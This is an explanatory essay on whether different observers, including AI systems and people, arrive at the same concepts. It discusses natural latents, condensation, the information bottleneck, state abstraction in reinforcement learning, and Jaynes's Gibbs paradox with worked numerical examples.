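Jenner and colleagues made a more general version of this criticism, that every definition of natural abstractions depends on the choice of variables. In their example, two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each position carries information about the other, so the description contains redundant information. Describing the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles removes the redundancy. Physicists use both descriptions, and it isn't clear which is right.

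Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because influences are local. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of spacetime, and that an agent's sensory data won't normally mix them either. Observers can still describe each patch as they like, but in his view that freedom doesn't affect which abstractions are natural. Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, although this mixes all of them. He also pointed out that a long series of local changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to a change involving a great many variables.

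Wentworth's reply works for the description of each cell. If Bob swaps the labels 0 and 1 in *c*₁, all the natural latents stay the same. The reply works less well for the grouping of the cells. Even if they lie in a row and each part has to be an unbroken stretch, there are three places to cut the row. Cutting after *c*₁ gives *A*, cutting after *c*₂ gives nothing, and cutting after *c*₃ gives *B*.

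The split matters much less if the world contains many copies of the same information. Suppose *A* appears in 100 cells and *B* in 100 others, and a coin flip assigns each cell to one of two parts. The chance that all the copies of *A* land in the same part is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so almost every split made this way gives both bits. With only two copies of *A*, the chance is one half. How closely Alice and Bob must agree on the split therefore depends on how many copies of the information their world contains, which the theorem does not specify.

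### Different sensors

Wentworth and Lorell don't consider observers with different sensors, but one can extend the theorem to some of these cases.

Suppose each of Alice's readings can be computed from Bob's reading of the same part, and that they agree on the probabilities of Alice's readings. Harwood's two cameras meet the first condition if the brightness of each pixel in the black-and-white picture is a function of the same pixel in the colour picture. If Alice has a natural latent, she can compute it from her reading of either part. Bob can compute her reading from his own, and then her latent, so her latent is redundant over his data too. The first half of the proof required only a redundant latent for Alice and a mediating latent for Bob, so any mediating latent over Bob's data determines Alice's natural latent, with the same error bound.

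The reverse doesn't hold. In the four-cell world, divided as Alice divided it, suppose Bob reads both bits in each part while Alice's sensors pick up only *A*. His natural latent is (*A*, *B*) and hers is *A*. His determines hers, but hers carries no information about *B*. Similarly, if an AI's sensors recorded everything that a person's senses do and more, any latents that fully explained its data would determine the person's natural latents, but the person's latents might not determine the AI's.

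Sensors can also differ so that neither observer's readings determine the other's. If Alice reads only *A* and Bob reads only *B*, each has a natural latent of 1 bit, and neither latent carries any information about the other. An observer can overcome this by adding the other's instrument to its own, as in the example of Soto's thermal camera. It can then read both bits, and a latent that explains all of its data determines both original latents.

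This extension works only if Alice's sensors keep the two parts separate. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent fair bits that Bob reads directly. He has no dependence to explain, so a constant is a natural latent for him. Alice has two instruments, each of which registers only whether the bits match. Her readings always agree, so "match or no match" is a natural latent for her. Bob could compute it from his data, but his latent doesn't determine it.

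### Two views of the same room

Observers often have the same kind of sensor in different places. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) describes Alice and Bob watching one room through cameras in opposite corners, each seeing only their own feed. Here the two feeds are *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice and Bob must each be able to determine a shared concept from their own feed, and ideally the concept also explains everything the feeds have in common.

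With any realistic noise, no concept does both exactly. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) illustrates this with a fair bit that Alice sees directly. Bob sees a copy, which is replaced by a random bit 1 per cent of the time. This noise reduces the mutual information between the two bits only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but it reduces the amount that both observers can determine with certainty from 1 bit to zero. If Alice and Bob each apply a rule to what they see, and their answers must always match, then Bob's rule must give the same answer for 0 and 1, because Alice's 0 can occur with either. The same is true of Alice's rule, so their shared answer never varies.

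*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* measures how far a shared concept falls short. The part of a concept that Bob's feed would still reveal to Alice, after she has seen her own feed, is Alice's remainder, and Bob has a remainder of his own. For any latent and any two feeds,

$$r_A + r_B = \big[\,I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2)\,\big] + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

where *I* is mutual information. The expression in brackets is what the concept contains beyond the information the feeds share, and the last term is the shared information that it fails to explain. Alice and Bob can have small remainders only if the concept contains little extra and explains nearly everything.

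If the feeds have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with correlation ρ, a concept that explains everything they share leaves each observer with a remainder of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, and drops to zero only when the feeds are identical. Leaving some of the shared information unexplained reduces the remainders, but when the feeds are nearly identical, the larger of the two kinds of error cannot fall below about a fifth of a bit.

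A die of unknown bias gives the same half bit. Alice and Bob each see their own long run of rolls. Adding Bob's run would double Alice's data and so halve the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however many rolls she has already seen. The bias can still be treated as approximately natural, because Alice and Bob agree on its leading digits and the missing half bit concerns the finer ones.

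*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. How much this matters in practice depends on how far their views overlap. At a correlation of 0.9999, two Gaussian feeds share about 6.1 bits, and each observer is missing less than half a bit of a concept that fully explains what the feeds share. At a correlation of 0.5, the feeds share only 0.21 bits, and each observer is missing 0.29 bits of such a concept, which is more than the feeds have in common.

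### Different speeds

Two observers with the same sensors can also compare states of the world over different time intervals. For example, a system might have two independent bits, a fast one that flips with probability one in a thousand at each step and a slow one that flips with probability one in a billion. An observer takes two snapshots of the system and treats them as the two parts.

If a latent includes a bit's value at the first snapshot, it has a redundancy error, because the second snapshot doesn't determine that value with certainty. Leaving the bit out causes a mediation error instead, because the snapshots share information about the bit that the latent doesn't explain. The table gives both errors in bits.

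| Steps between snapshots | Fast bit included | Fast bit left out | Slow bit included | Slow bit left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 million | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 10 billion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For an observer that compares states one step apart, the natural latent includes both bits, and the fast bit adds an error of only about 0.011 bits. For one that compares states 10,000 steps apart, it includes only the slow bit. The two observers therefore have different natural latents, although they share a world and have the same sensors. As with finer and coarser sensors, the difference is one-sided, because the slow bit is in both latents and the first observer could find the second's latent by saving a state and comparing it with the state 10,000 steps later.

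At 100 steps the fast bit has about a 9 per cent chance of having changed, and it fits badly whether the observer includes it or not. One compromise is to use the bit's value at step 50. This value explains everything that the two snapshots share about the bit, but either snapshot alone leaves about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about it, which is a large error for a concept that contains at most 1 bit. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* works through a nearly identical case, a bit with a 10 per cent chance of flipping. The two versions of that bit share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that fully explains the connection contains 0.873 bits, and no informative latent can be determined with certainty from each version alone.

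Wentworth and Lorell avoid this range in their informal Markov chain example by assuming that each component of the state has either almost certainly survived the interval or been thoroughly scrambled. The two bits satisfy this assumption at 10,000 steps but not at 100. In a system whose processes run at every speed from fast to slow, some components will be only partly scrambled whatever interval the observer chooses.

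Jenner and colleagues raised a related objection to the telephone theorem. It concerns the limit of infinite distance, but they argued that most interesting abstractions exist at finite distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes it out long before it could matter in another galaxy. They asked whether abstraction comes in discrete levels or varies continuously. They also pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary that survives, although Wentworth had cited it as evidence that such summaries are small.

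Wentworth agreed that finite distances were the right setting and said he had been working on them for months. They had proved harder than he expected, and he conceded that he had been overexcited when he made one of the stronger claims. The 2025 theorem applies at finite distances because it gives an explicit error for any two parts, but it doesn't establish that a good natural latent exists between them. For the fast bit at 100 steps, the theorem holds but guarantees very little because the errors on the right-hand side of the bound are large.

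### Predictions that nearly agree

So far Alice and Bob have assigned exactly the same probabilities to whatever they both observe. Real observers learn from different data, so their probabilities will differ at least slightly. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but in general it does not tolerate small disagreements about probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell, who had hoped that it would, showed this in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

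Their counterexample is a communication channel whose input, *X*₁, is a million random bits. The output, *X*₂, equals the input if the channel works and is a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to its being broken. Bob gives the same probability to its working.

Alice's natural latent is the whole message, since she is almost certain that the input and output both contain it. Bob's is a constant, since he expects the input and output to have nothing in common. Each latent satisfies the conditions to within a billionth of a bit under that observer's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities is only about 50 bits in either direction, but the latents differ by a million bits. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to a channel of *N* bits and a tiny probability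 of 2⁻ᴹ, which gives a divergence of about *M* bits and errors of about *N*/2ᴹ. By making *M* and *N* large, with 2ᴹ much larger than *N*, they can make the errors arbitrarily small while the difference between the latents grows exponentially relative to the divergence.

So two observers whose data differ slightly may still form different concepts, even if their predictions differ little on average. A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gave a realistic example, in which scientists have two rival theories of how to predict brain activity and a short paper reports an experiment that decides between them. A researcher who has read the paper may divide up the brain quite differently from one who hasn't, although their data are otherwise the same. The commenter questioned whether this sensitivity is a defect, since decisive evidence ought to change people's concepts.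 Another commenter compared it to a phase change, where one should expect a small cause to have a large effect.

A divergence of fifty bits is small only compared with a million. The example depends on Alice and Bob each being almost certain of something the other thinks practically impossible. For a million-bit channel, *M* has to be well above 20 before the errors become small. If *M* were 10, the errors would be close to 1,000 bits and neither latent would be natural. The construction therefore doesn't cover observers whose predictions differ by a fraction of a bit. The observers would also soon agree if they could both see the two ends of the channel. A broken channel has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of reproducing the message by chance, so a single transmission would show whether the channel was working at the time.

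The commenter who described the brain theories doubted that two slightly different training sets, or a person's experience and a language model's training data, would differ in the way Alice's and Bob's probabilities do. The person he was arguing with replied that the counterexample still disproves what many people had hoped, that sharing the observables and roughly agreeing about them would be enough to fix the latent. Both are right, because the counterexample refutes the general guarantee, but how often real observers differ in this way is an empirical question.

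Some other latents available to Alice and Bob match much better. Wentworth and Lorell build one by resampling. They draw a fresh value for each part, given the other part, and use the fresh values as the latent. Alice's version still contains about a million bits more than Bob's, but what any given value implies about *X* differs by only about 100 bits on average. A simpler latent, which is the message if the two ends match and a blank if they don't, has the same advantage. It is almost exactly natural under both Alice's and Bob's probabilities. Alice expects to find a message and Bob expects a blank, but they have the same concept and disagree only about its likely value. Another suggestion in the comments was that people torn between two incompatible theories keep a separate set of concepts for each one instead of blending them, which has much the same effect.

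In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that resampled latents match in general, with an error that depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ. They called the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of parts, but it is usable when there are only a few. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, from August 2024, proves that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of several distributions is natural over each distribution in the mixture. Two observers who looked for latents that are robustly natural over their pooled probabilities would therefore find latents that are also natural over each observer's own probabilities.

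Wentworth and Lorell also considered defining naturalness by a single true distribution for the environment, which each observer can only estimate. Alice and Bob would then no longer have to agree exactly with each other, but each would need to know the environment's statistics well enough to tell which latents are natural in it. They would still have to divide the observables in the same way.

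## How the questions an observer asks shape its concepts

The agreement theorem in *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observables, but it doesn't depend on what they want to know about them. Sam Eisenstat, another AI alignment theorist, starts instead from a list of questions. His theory, condensation, describes the best way to organise information for an observer who will have to answer questions from the list. In this theory, the observer's concepts are the parts of a well-organised store of information.

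Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks can't memorise the answers, so they keep notebooks and tag each one with the questions it helps to answer. Once a guest has asked everything, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The system is judged only by how much text the clerk fetches, not by how much shelf space the notebooks take up or how much thinking the clerk does.

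Suppose the list includes one question about fluid mechanics and another about population dynamics, both of which need differential equations. If the clerks copy the equations into both notebooks, they fetch the same pages twice for a guest who asks both questions. If they combine everything in one notebook, they fetch irrelevant pages for a guest who asks only one. They fetch the fewest pages by keeping the differential equations in a separate notebook tagged with both questions. A notebook tagged with every question on the list holds the information common to all the answers, and a notebook with a single tag holds the remaining detail that matters only to that question.

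Ordinary compression instead aims to make the whole store as short as possible, and one usually has to unpack all of it before answering any question. Demski compares the result to a blob, and condensation to the forming of separate droplets.

### The score and the perfect case

In the mathematical version, the answers to the questions are random variables *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, which Eisenstat calls given variables. He avoided the word "observables" because anyone who divides observations into variables has already imposed concepts on them. The given variables can be things the observer already believes in, even if they aren't observable, so new concepts may build on old ones.

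Each notebook becomes a latent *Y_A*, where *A* is the set of questions on its tags. The latents tagged with a question must together determine its answer. For a guest who asks a set of questions *S*, the conditioned score is

$$\sum_{A \cap S \neq \varnothing} H\big(Y_A \mid \text{all } Y_B \text{ with } B \supsetneq A\big)$$

The sum covers every notebook that the clerk fetches. It uses conditional entropy because a clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches every notebook that has all of its tags and more. The notebook on fluid mechanics can therefore build on the one on differential equations, and only what it adds counts towards the sum. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which counts each notebook in full, as though the clerk had to read it without the others.

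Neither score can be lower than *H*(*X_S*), the joint entropy of the answers, because nobody can record the answers in fewer bits on average. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals this minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect if and only if two conditions hold. The first is that the answer to any one question in *A* determines *Y_A*, which is redundancy again, restricted to the questions on the notebook's tags. The second, which corresponds to mediation, is that *Y_A* is independent of all the other notebooks except those whose tags are a subset of *A*, given the notebooks with larger tag sets that include *A*.

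In the perfect case, an observer's concepts already make every possible question as easy to answer as possible, so learning that one question is a thousand times more common than another would give the observer no reason to change them. The set of possible questions still matters a great deal.

### Three bits and three observers

Suppose a world consists of three independent fair coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*, and an observer has two questions, "what are *a* and *b*?" and "what are *a* and *c*?" The best way to store the flips is in three separate records, with *a* labelled for both questions and *b* and *c* each labelled for one. Answering either question then requires reading 2 bits, and answering both requires reading 3, which is the minimum in each case. If the observer kept one record per question, answering both would require reading 4 bits, because *a* would be stored twice. If it kept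 all three flips in a single record, answering just one question would require reading 3 bits.

A second observer wants to know (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*). For this observer, *b* is the shared concept, and *a* is a detail that matters to only one question. The three flips are statistically interchangeable, so the difference comes entirely from the two observers' lists of questions.

A third observer asks about all three pairs. The best filing gives each flip its own notebook, tagged with the two questions that involve it. Any one question brings out two notebooks, and any two questions bring out all three, so this filing is again perfect. If the three pairs are the parts of a split, the strict definition gives no natural latent, because each flip is missing from one of the pairs. The weaker definition, which requires only that one can recover the latent after ignoring any one part, gives all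 three flips as a single latent. Condensation separates that latent into *a*, *b* and *c*.

An observer's concepts also depend on how it divides its curiosity into questions. If it has one question, "what are *a*, *b* and *c*?", a single notebook with 3 bits is perfect. If it has three separate questions, it needs three notebooks and has no shared concepts. Demski raises a related worry that a request for the capitals of France and Germany could count as two questions or as one longer question. The theory needs its rule about asking several questions at once, even though this ambiguity makes it tempting to drop the rule, and he thinks the rule is hard to justify except by the results it gives.

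### What two good condensations have in common

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same questions. Eisenstat's comparison theorem shows that their concepts correspond, though not notebook by notebook. For any set of tags, Alice's stack is all of her notebooks that have at least those tags, and Bob's stack is defined the same way. The two stacks determine each other.

The first observer's questions, (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*), show why the theorem has to refer to stacks. In the notebook for the first question, Alice writes *b*, while Bob writes whether *a* and *b* match. Bob's method works just as well, because he always fetches *a* along with that notebook and can work out *b* from the two. But *b* is statistically independent of whether *a* and *b* match, so neither notebook alone gives any information about the other. Someone who tried to translate Bob's notebook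 without *a* would wrongly conclude that he had an alien concept.

Perfect condensations are rare. Demski gives the bias of a coin as an example of a notebook with every tag, where the questions are the outcomes of many flips. But a single flip doesn't determine the bias, so the first condition fails, just as redundancy failed for single flips in the theory of natural latents. A usable theorem therefore has to allow for approximation. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) reports a proof that two sets of latents will approximately correspond under some natural conditions.

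Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, gives one version of those conditions. It defines a condensation as "almost perfect" when there are not too many latents, the latents are approximately independent in the right pattern, and each latent can be nearly determined from any sufficiently large group of the questions it helps to answer. In Eisenstat's example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two different dice from a bag of biased dice. The biases of the dice meet these conditions if each die contributes to enough observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones.

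How closely Alice's and Bob's concepts match then depends on how well separated each condensation is. A condensation is well separated if, for any two of its concepts, at least one helps with many questions that the other doesn't. If both condensations are well separated, the concepts should match one to one. If neither is, each of Alice's concepts should follow from a small set of Bob's, and each of Bob's from a small set of Alice's. Eisenstat says such theorems can be proved, but he gives no proof in the survey and wants less artificial examples.

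His own example of the weaker kind of match is a random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at random. The questions are about the walker's position at each moment. Alice summarises the walk by the position at a moment near the middle, then at a moment within each half, and so on for smaller and smaller segments. Bob does the same but picks different moments. Both summaries have the right pattern of independence, and no rule makes one better than the other. Each of Alice's positions can be predicted fairly well from a few of Bob's, but it need not equal any of them.

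A picture of a tree has the same problem. An observer might have one concept for the tree's rough shape and others for its branches. If the branches are tiny compared with the tree, a sample of points that misses a branch still gives the rough shape, so the two kinds of concept separate cleanly. When a branch is nearly as large as the tree, information about the two gets mixed up. Eisenstat suggests a more flexible definition, in which the theorist chooses which groups of points cover an object well enough. Counting points is not enough, because scattered points reveal more about a shape than the same number bunched together. He would prefer the theorist's choice to be approximately unique as well, since otherwise observers could disagree about that too.

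### Is condensation less objective than Wentworth's theory?

According to Demski's *Condensation*, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests that there is a universally correct way to represent things. He prefers to say that agents can share concepts without any set of concepts being the correct one. Demski remarks that the mathematics, as it stands, doesn't reflect this view, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to translation.

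Demski is right about the theorem, but the correct set depends on the list of questions. In the world of three flips, *a* is the shared concept for the first observer and *b* for the second, and neither observer is mistaken. The mathematics objectively determines which concepts suit a given list, but not which list an observer should have. Whether that supports Eisenstat's view depends on how much real observers' lists differ.

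Even a shared list of questions may not be enough, because some lists have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. Let *a* and *b* be independent fair coin flips, and let the questions be "what is *a*?", "what is *b*?" and "do they match?" Any two of the answers determine the third, but no two of them share any information, so there is nothing to put in a notebook tagged for more than one question. If each answer goes in its own notebook, a guest who asks all three questions has to read three bits when two would be enough, while other guests read nothing extra.

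| Notebooks | Guest who costs an extra bit |
|---|---|
| One for each question | Asks all three questions |
| *a* and *b* | Asks only whether they match |
| *a* and the match | Asks only for *b* |
| *b* and the match | Asks only for *a* |

The best filing now depends on how likely each question is. If guests rarely ask about *b* alone, the clerks should store *a* and the match and work out *b* when they need it. An observer with the same questions but different odds would store something else. An observer who never asked whether the flips match would have a perfect condensation, but would no longer have one after adding that question.

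The size of the questions has a similar effect. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* replaces the notebooks with pieces of computer code that together generate an image of two red squares on a black background. The ideal pieces are a general description of a red square, a short description of each particular square, a description of the background colour, and a top piece that specifies how to combine them. This arrangement is close to the best possible for someone who asks about all the pixels of one square, but it is wasteful for someone who asks about a single pixel in that square, because producing that one colour takes three pieces of code. "Red square" is therefore a good concept for an observer with questions about squares, while an observer that only asked about single pixels would do better with a plain list of each pixel's colour.

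The theory also leaves out most of an observer's limits, including those on computation and, in the notebook version, storage. Demski would like to include the tradeoff between storage and retrieval. If the clerks only needed to save storage, they would do best to compress everything together, but if they only needed to make retrieval easy and could look up exactly what each guest needed, they would write out every possible answer separately. He expects useful abstractions to fall between these extremes, which would make an observer's concepts depend on the size of its memory as well as its questions.

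### Two older ways to build in a purpose

Researchers in other fields have long defined good summaries relative to a purpose. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek did so in *The Information Bottleneck Method* (1999). Their method summarises data *X* in a variable *T*, and it judges the summary by what it reveals about a second variable, *Y*, the relevance variable. The best summary minimises

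$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The first term is the amount of information the summary keeps about the data, which should be small. The second is the amount it provides about the relevance variable, and β sets how much weight this gets relative to the first. If *X* is a recording of speech and *Y* is the words spoken, the summary will keep the words and lose most of what is distinctive about the voice. If *Y* is the speaker's identity, the voice matters more than the words.

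The value of β affects the summary too. Suppose *X* is two independent fair bits, and *Y* consists of an exact copy of the first bit and a copy of the second that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The first bit is worth keeping once β is above 1, but the second isn't worth keeping, even in part, until β reaches about 1.56. Two observers who care about the same *Y* can therefore have different concepts because one of them puts more weight on saving memory.

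Wentworth defines an abstraction as the information that stays relevant far away. This resembles an information bottleneck in which the relevance variable, *Y*, is everything far away, so the layout of the world determines what counts as relevant. That is an improvement if most observers care about something far away, but it doesn't help an observer that cares about something else.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to earn rewards by trial and error, has a theory of which differences between states an agent can ignore. An agent with too many states to consider can group some of them and treat them alike. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), by Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman, puts five such groupings in order. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

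| Preserved by the grouping | Two states may share a group only if |
|---|---|
| The dynamics and rewards | Each action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group |
| The value of every action under any policy | Each action has the same value in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Each action has the same value in both, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards |
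| The best action and its value | They have a best action in common, with the same value in both |
| The best action | They have a best action in common |

Each condition implies the one below it, so the groups can get larger towards the bottom of the table. For example, suppose a robot in a row of five rooms has to reach a charger in the middle room as soon as possible, and a lamp flickers at random in each room. The first four groupings can all ignore the lamps, but they need five groups, one per room. The last grouping needs only three, because the robot should go right from either room on the left, left from either room on the right, and stay put at the charger.

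The coarsest grouping takes the least computation to use but is the least adaptable. If someone moves the charger to the room at the far left, a robot that distinguishes all five rooms can plan a new route, but one that has merged the two left-hand rooms can't tell whether it has arrived. Li, Walsh and Littman also found that an agent that plans with the last grouping may settle on a poor policy, while the other four are safe for planning.

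Even the grouping that preserves the dynamics depends on what the agent is rewarded for. The robot can ignore the lamps only because noticing them earns it no reward. If its job were to report which lamps were on, all of these groupings would have to separate states in which different lamps were on. If it earned the same reward whatever it did, the first condition would let it put every state in a single group.

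### A game with 36 pixels

Harwood's recolouring game, from *Abstractions are not Natural*, lets us measure how concepts change with goals. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. The agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps the agent receives a score, and the game starts again from a random board.

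Under the first scoring rule, the agent gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. It can play perfectly with a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, and Harwood expects a system to do something like that if it is under no pressure to be brief. Under pressure to write a short program, it should instead sort the pixels into a top half and a bottom half, with 18 in each. So even with a single goal, the agent forms the compact concept only because it has some reason to keep its program short.

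The second rule gives a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the central 4-by-4 square. An agent with this rule needs the concepts "rim" (20 pixels) and "centre" (16 pixels), but not "top" and "bottom". The two agents share a world, sensors and limits, but each of one agent's concepts overlaps both of the other's.

Suppose that one agent may face either rule and learns which only when the game starts. It can treat two pixels alike only if both rules treat them alike. This leaves four groups: 10 pixels in the top part of the rim, 10 in the bottom part, and 8 in each half of the centre. The agent can combine these groups to form the regions for either rule. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* reached a similar result by putting both of Harwood's agents on the same board. Each then has to learn the other's regions to predict its moves.

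The groups get smaller as the goals become more varied. An agent that may face any of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible target patterns can't group any pixels, because any two pixels require different colours in half of the patterns. Six well-chosen patterns are enough to distinguish all 36 pixels, since six black-or-white choices allow 64 combinations and each pixel can have its own.

Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gave a mathematical form to the idea that general-purpose agents converge on compact concepts because they have to be ready for many goals. The result is awkward for that idea. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and Wentworth thought their theorem proved much less. In his stronger version, the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, an agent observes a system, stores something in memory,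 and only then learns its goal. It must then act using that memory. If the possible goals are varied enough, its memory must distinguish any two observations that would lead it to assign different probabilities to the system's states, so in effect it has to remember everything it has learned about the system.

In a variant of the pixel game, the agent sees a random board once. Someone then covers the board, names a target pattern and asks how many pixels match it. If the agent knows in advance that the pattern will have a black top half, it can store a single count, which contains about 3.6 bits of information. If the pattern may instead have a white rim, the agent needs two counts, which together contain about 6.3 bits. If any pattern is possible, it has to remember all 36 bits, because the counts for two patterns that differ at only one pixel reveal that pixel's colour.

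Wentworth's theorem therefore gives a kind of convergence. Any two agents with sufficiently varied goals and the same observations must store the same information, however much their goals differ. But on a random board, they both store the entire board. Varied goals therefore don't make the agents' concepts compact, so the compactness has to come from something else.

One possible source is the environment. Suppose the board consists of four 3-by-3 blocks, that all nine pixels in a block always have the same colour, and that flipping one pixel flips its whole block. An agent that may face any of the 69 billion patterns now needs only 4 bits to remember the board. The patterns also lead to only 16 best boards, since the best the agent can do is give each block the colour that most of its pixels should have. "Block" is therefore a useful concept for this agent whatever its goal. Another commenter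 on *Abstractions are not Natural* described the natural abstraction hypothesis similarly, as the claim that the world has a small number of levers that control most of what happens in the long run. Agents with very different long-term goals would then all want to understand those levers.

The other source of compactness is a limit on the agent's memory. An agent with room for only ten bits must discard most of the random board, and what it should keep depends on which patterns it expects. It could keep the two counts for Harwood's rules, or the exact colours of ten pixels. This kind of compactness depends on the observer's interests, because agents with equal memories but different expectations will keep different things.

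Wentworth's argument depends on the first source. In his gas example, the few conserved quantities serve the same purpose as the four blocks, no matter which molecule's later position an agent wants to know.

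## Evidence from physics on measurement, chaos and scale

Gases are Wentworth's favourite example of a system that determines its own summary, independent of the observer. Physicists have also studied observer dependence most carefully in gases, where the difficulty is with entropy. In thermodynamics, the entropy of a gas is proportional to the logarithm of the number of microstates that fit its large-scale description. Two observers who describe the same gas with different large-scale variables can therefore assign it different entropies.

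### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which nobody today can tell apart. They differ only in that A2 dissolves in whifnium, an element that chemists won't discover until the next century. A box has a partition down the middle, with one mole of A1 on the left and one mole of A2 on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix.

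To a chemist today, nothing has happened. There was argon on both sides before and there is argon on both sides now, and she can restore the original state, as she describes it, by putting the partition back. She says that the entropy has not changed, and this account correctly predicts every measurement she can make. A later chemist who has whifnium says that each gas has spread into twice its original volume. For *n* moles in total, mixed from equal volumes, the entropy rises by *nR* ln 2. Here that is

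$$2R\ln 2 = 2 \times 8.314 \times 0.693 \approx 11.5 \text{ J/K}$$

The later chemist can turn the difference into work. Before removing the partition, he puts a whifnium piston beside it. A2 passes through the piston but A1 can't, so A1 pushes the piston along as it expands. A second piston, made of another undiscovered element, lets A1 through and blocks A2. If he moves both pistons slowly at constant temperature, they deliver work equal to the temperature times the rise in entropy. At 300 K this is about 3.5 kilojoules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres.

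If the earlier chemist watched this, she would think it violated the second law of thermodynamics, because the surroundings have lost 3.5 kilojoules of heat, all of it has become work, and the argon looks the same as before. The later chemist sees no violation, because the argon's entropy has risen by exactly as much as the entropy of the surroundings has fallen. Jaynes adds a third chemist, who can split A2 into two kinds and use them to produce an apparent violation for the second chemist. He concludes that the second law holds only relative to a chosen set of large-scale variables, and that no one can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating those variables alone.

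Each chemist's account is correct for what that chemist can do. The later chemist could stop using his pistons and return to the old account, which would work as well as before. Jaynes compares this to fishing, where the number of fish you catch is an objective fact but depends on what you know about fish. Dieks (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality*, reports a near-consensus that this part of the puzzle is not mysterious, since in any actual situation two gases either can be separated or can't. Jaynes says that the discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, very nearly made the chemists' story real and left several textbooks confused about whether mixing isotopes raises the entropy.

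In this case, the natural latent depends on the observer. In a well-mixed gas, every large chunk has the same ratio of A1 to A2, and the total amount of each stays fixed. The ratio therefore belongs in the later chemist's natural latent, alongside temperature and density. It is missing from the earlier chemist's because none of her instruments responds to it.

The two chemists' concepts are still related, because the later chemist's summary determines the earlier one's, as usually happens when one observer's sensors are finer than another's. Jaynes also contrasts entropy with total energy and mass, which he regards as properties of the microstate. The quantities on Wentworth's list, which are energy, volume and the number of particles, are the same for both chemists. The list is incomplete for one of them, but everything on it is correct.

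### How quickly a gas forgets

Whifnium reveals a quantity that stays fixed. An instrument that only measures positions more precisely is much less useful, because collisions soon destroy the extra detail. In air at room temperature and pressure, a molecule is about 0.37 nanometres across and has an average speed of about 470 metres per second. It travels about 68 nanometres between collisions, which takes about 0.15 nanoseconds.

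Suppose an observer's estimate of the molecule's path is off sideways by a small distance δ. The molecule then strikes the next one slightly away from the expected spot, which changes its direction by an angle of roughly δ/*d*, where *d* is the diameter of a molecule. Over the next flight, of length ℓ, this angle produces a new sideways error of about

$$\delta' \approx \frac{\ell}{d}\,\delta \approx \frac{68}{0.37}\,\delta \approx 180\,\delta$$

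So the error grows roughly 200-fold per collision, although the exact factor depends on how squarely the molecules meet. An observer with sensors a million times sharper can predict only two or three more collisions (ln 10⁶ / ln 200 ≈ 2.6), or less than half a nanosecond further ahead. Even an initial error of one Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, far below anything physicists can measure) would grow to the full 68 nanometres in about 12 collisions, or less than two nanoseconds.

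This estimate overstates what an observer could predict because it ignores quantum mechanics. The more precisely an instrument measures a molecule's sideways position, the less certain its sideways velocity becomes. For a nitrogen molecule in ordinary air, the best trade-off between the two still leaves an error of about 0.6 nanometres by the next collision, which is more than the width of the molecule. No instrument could therefore let an observer reliably predict how the molecule will bounce.

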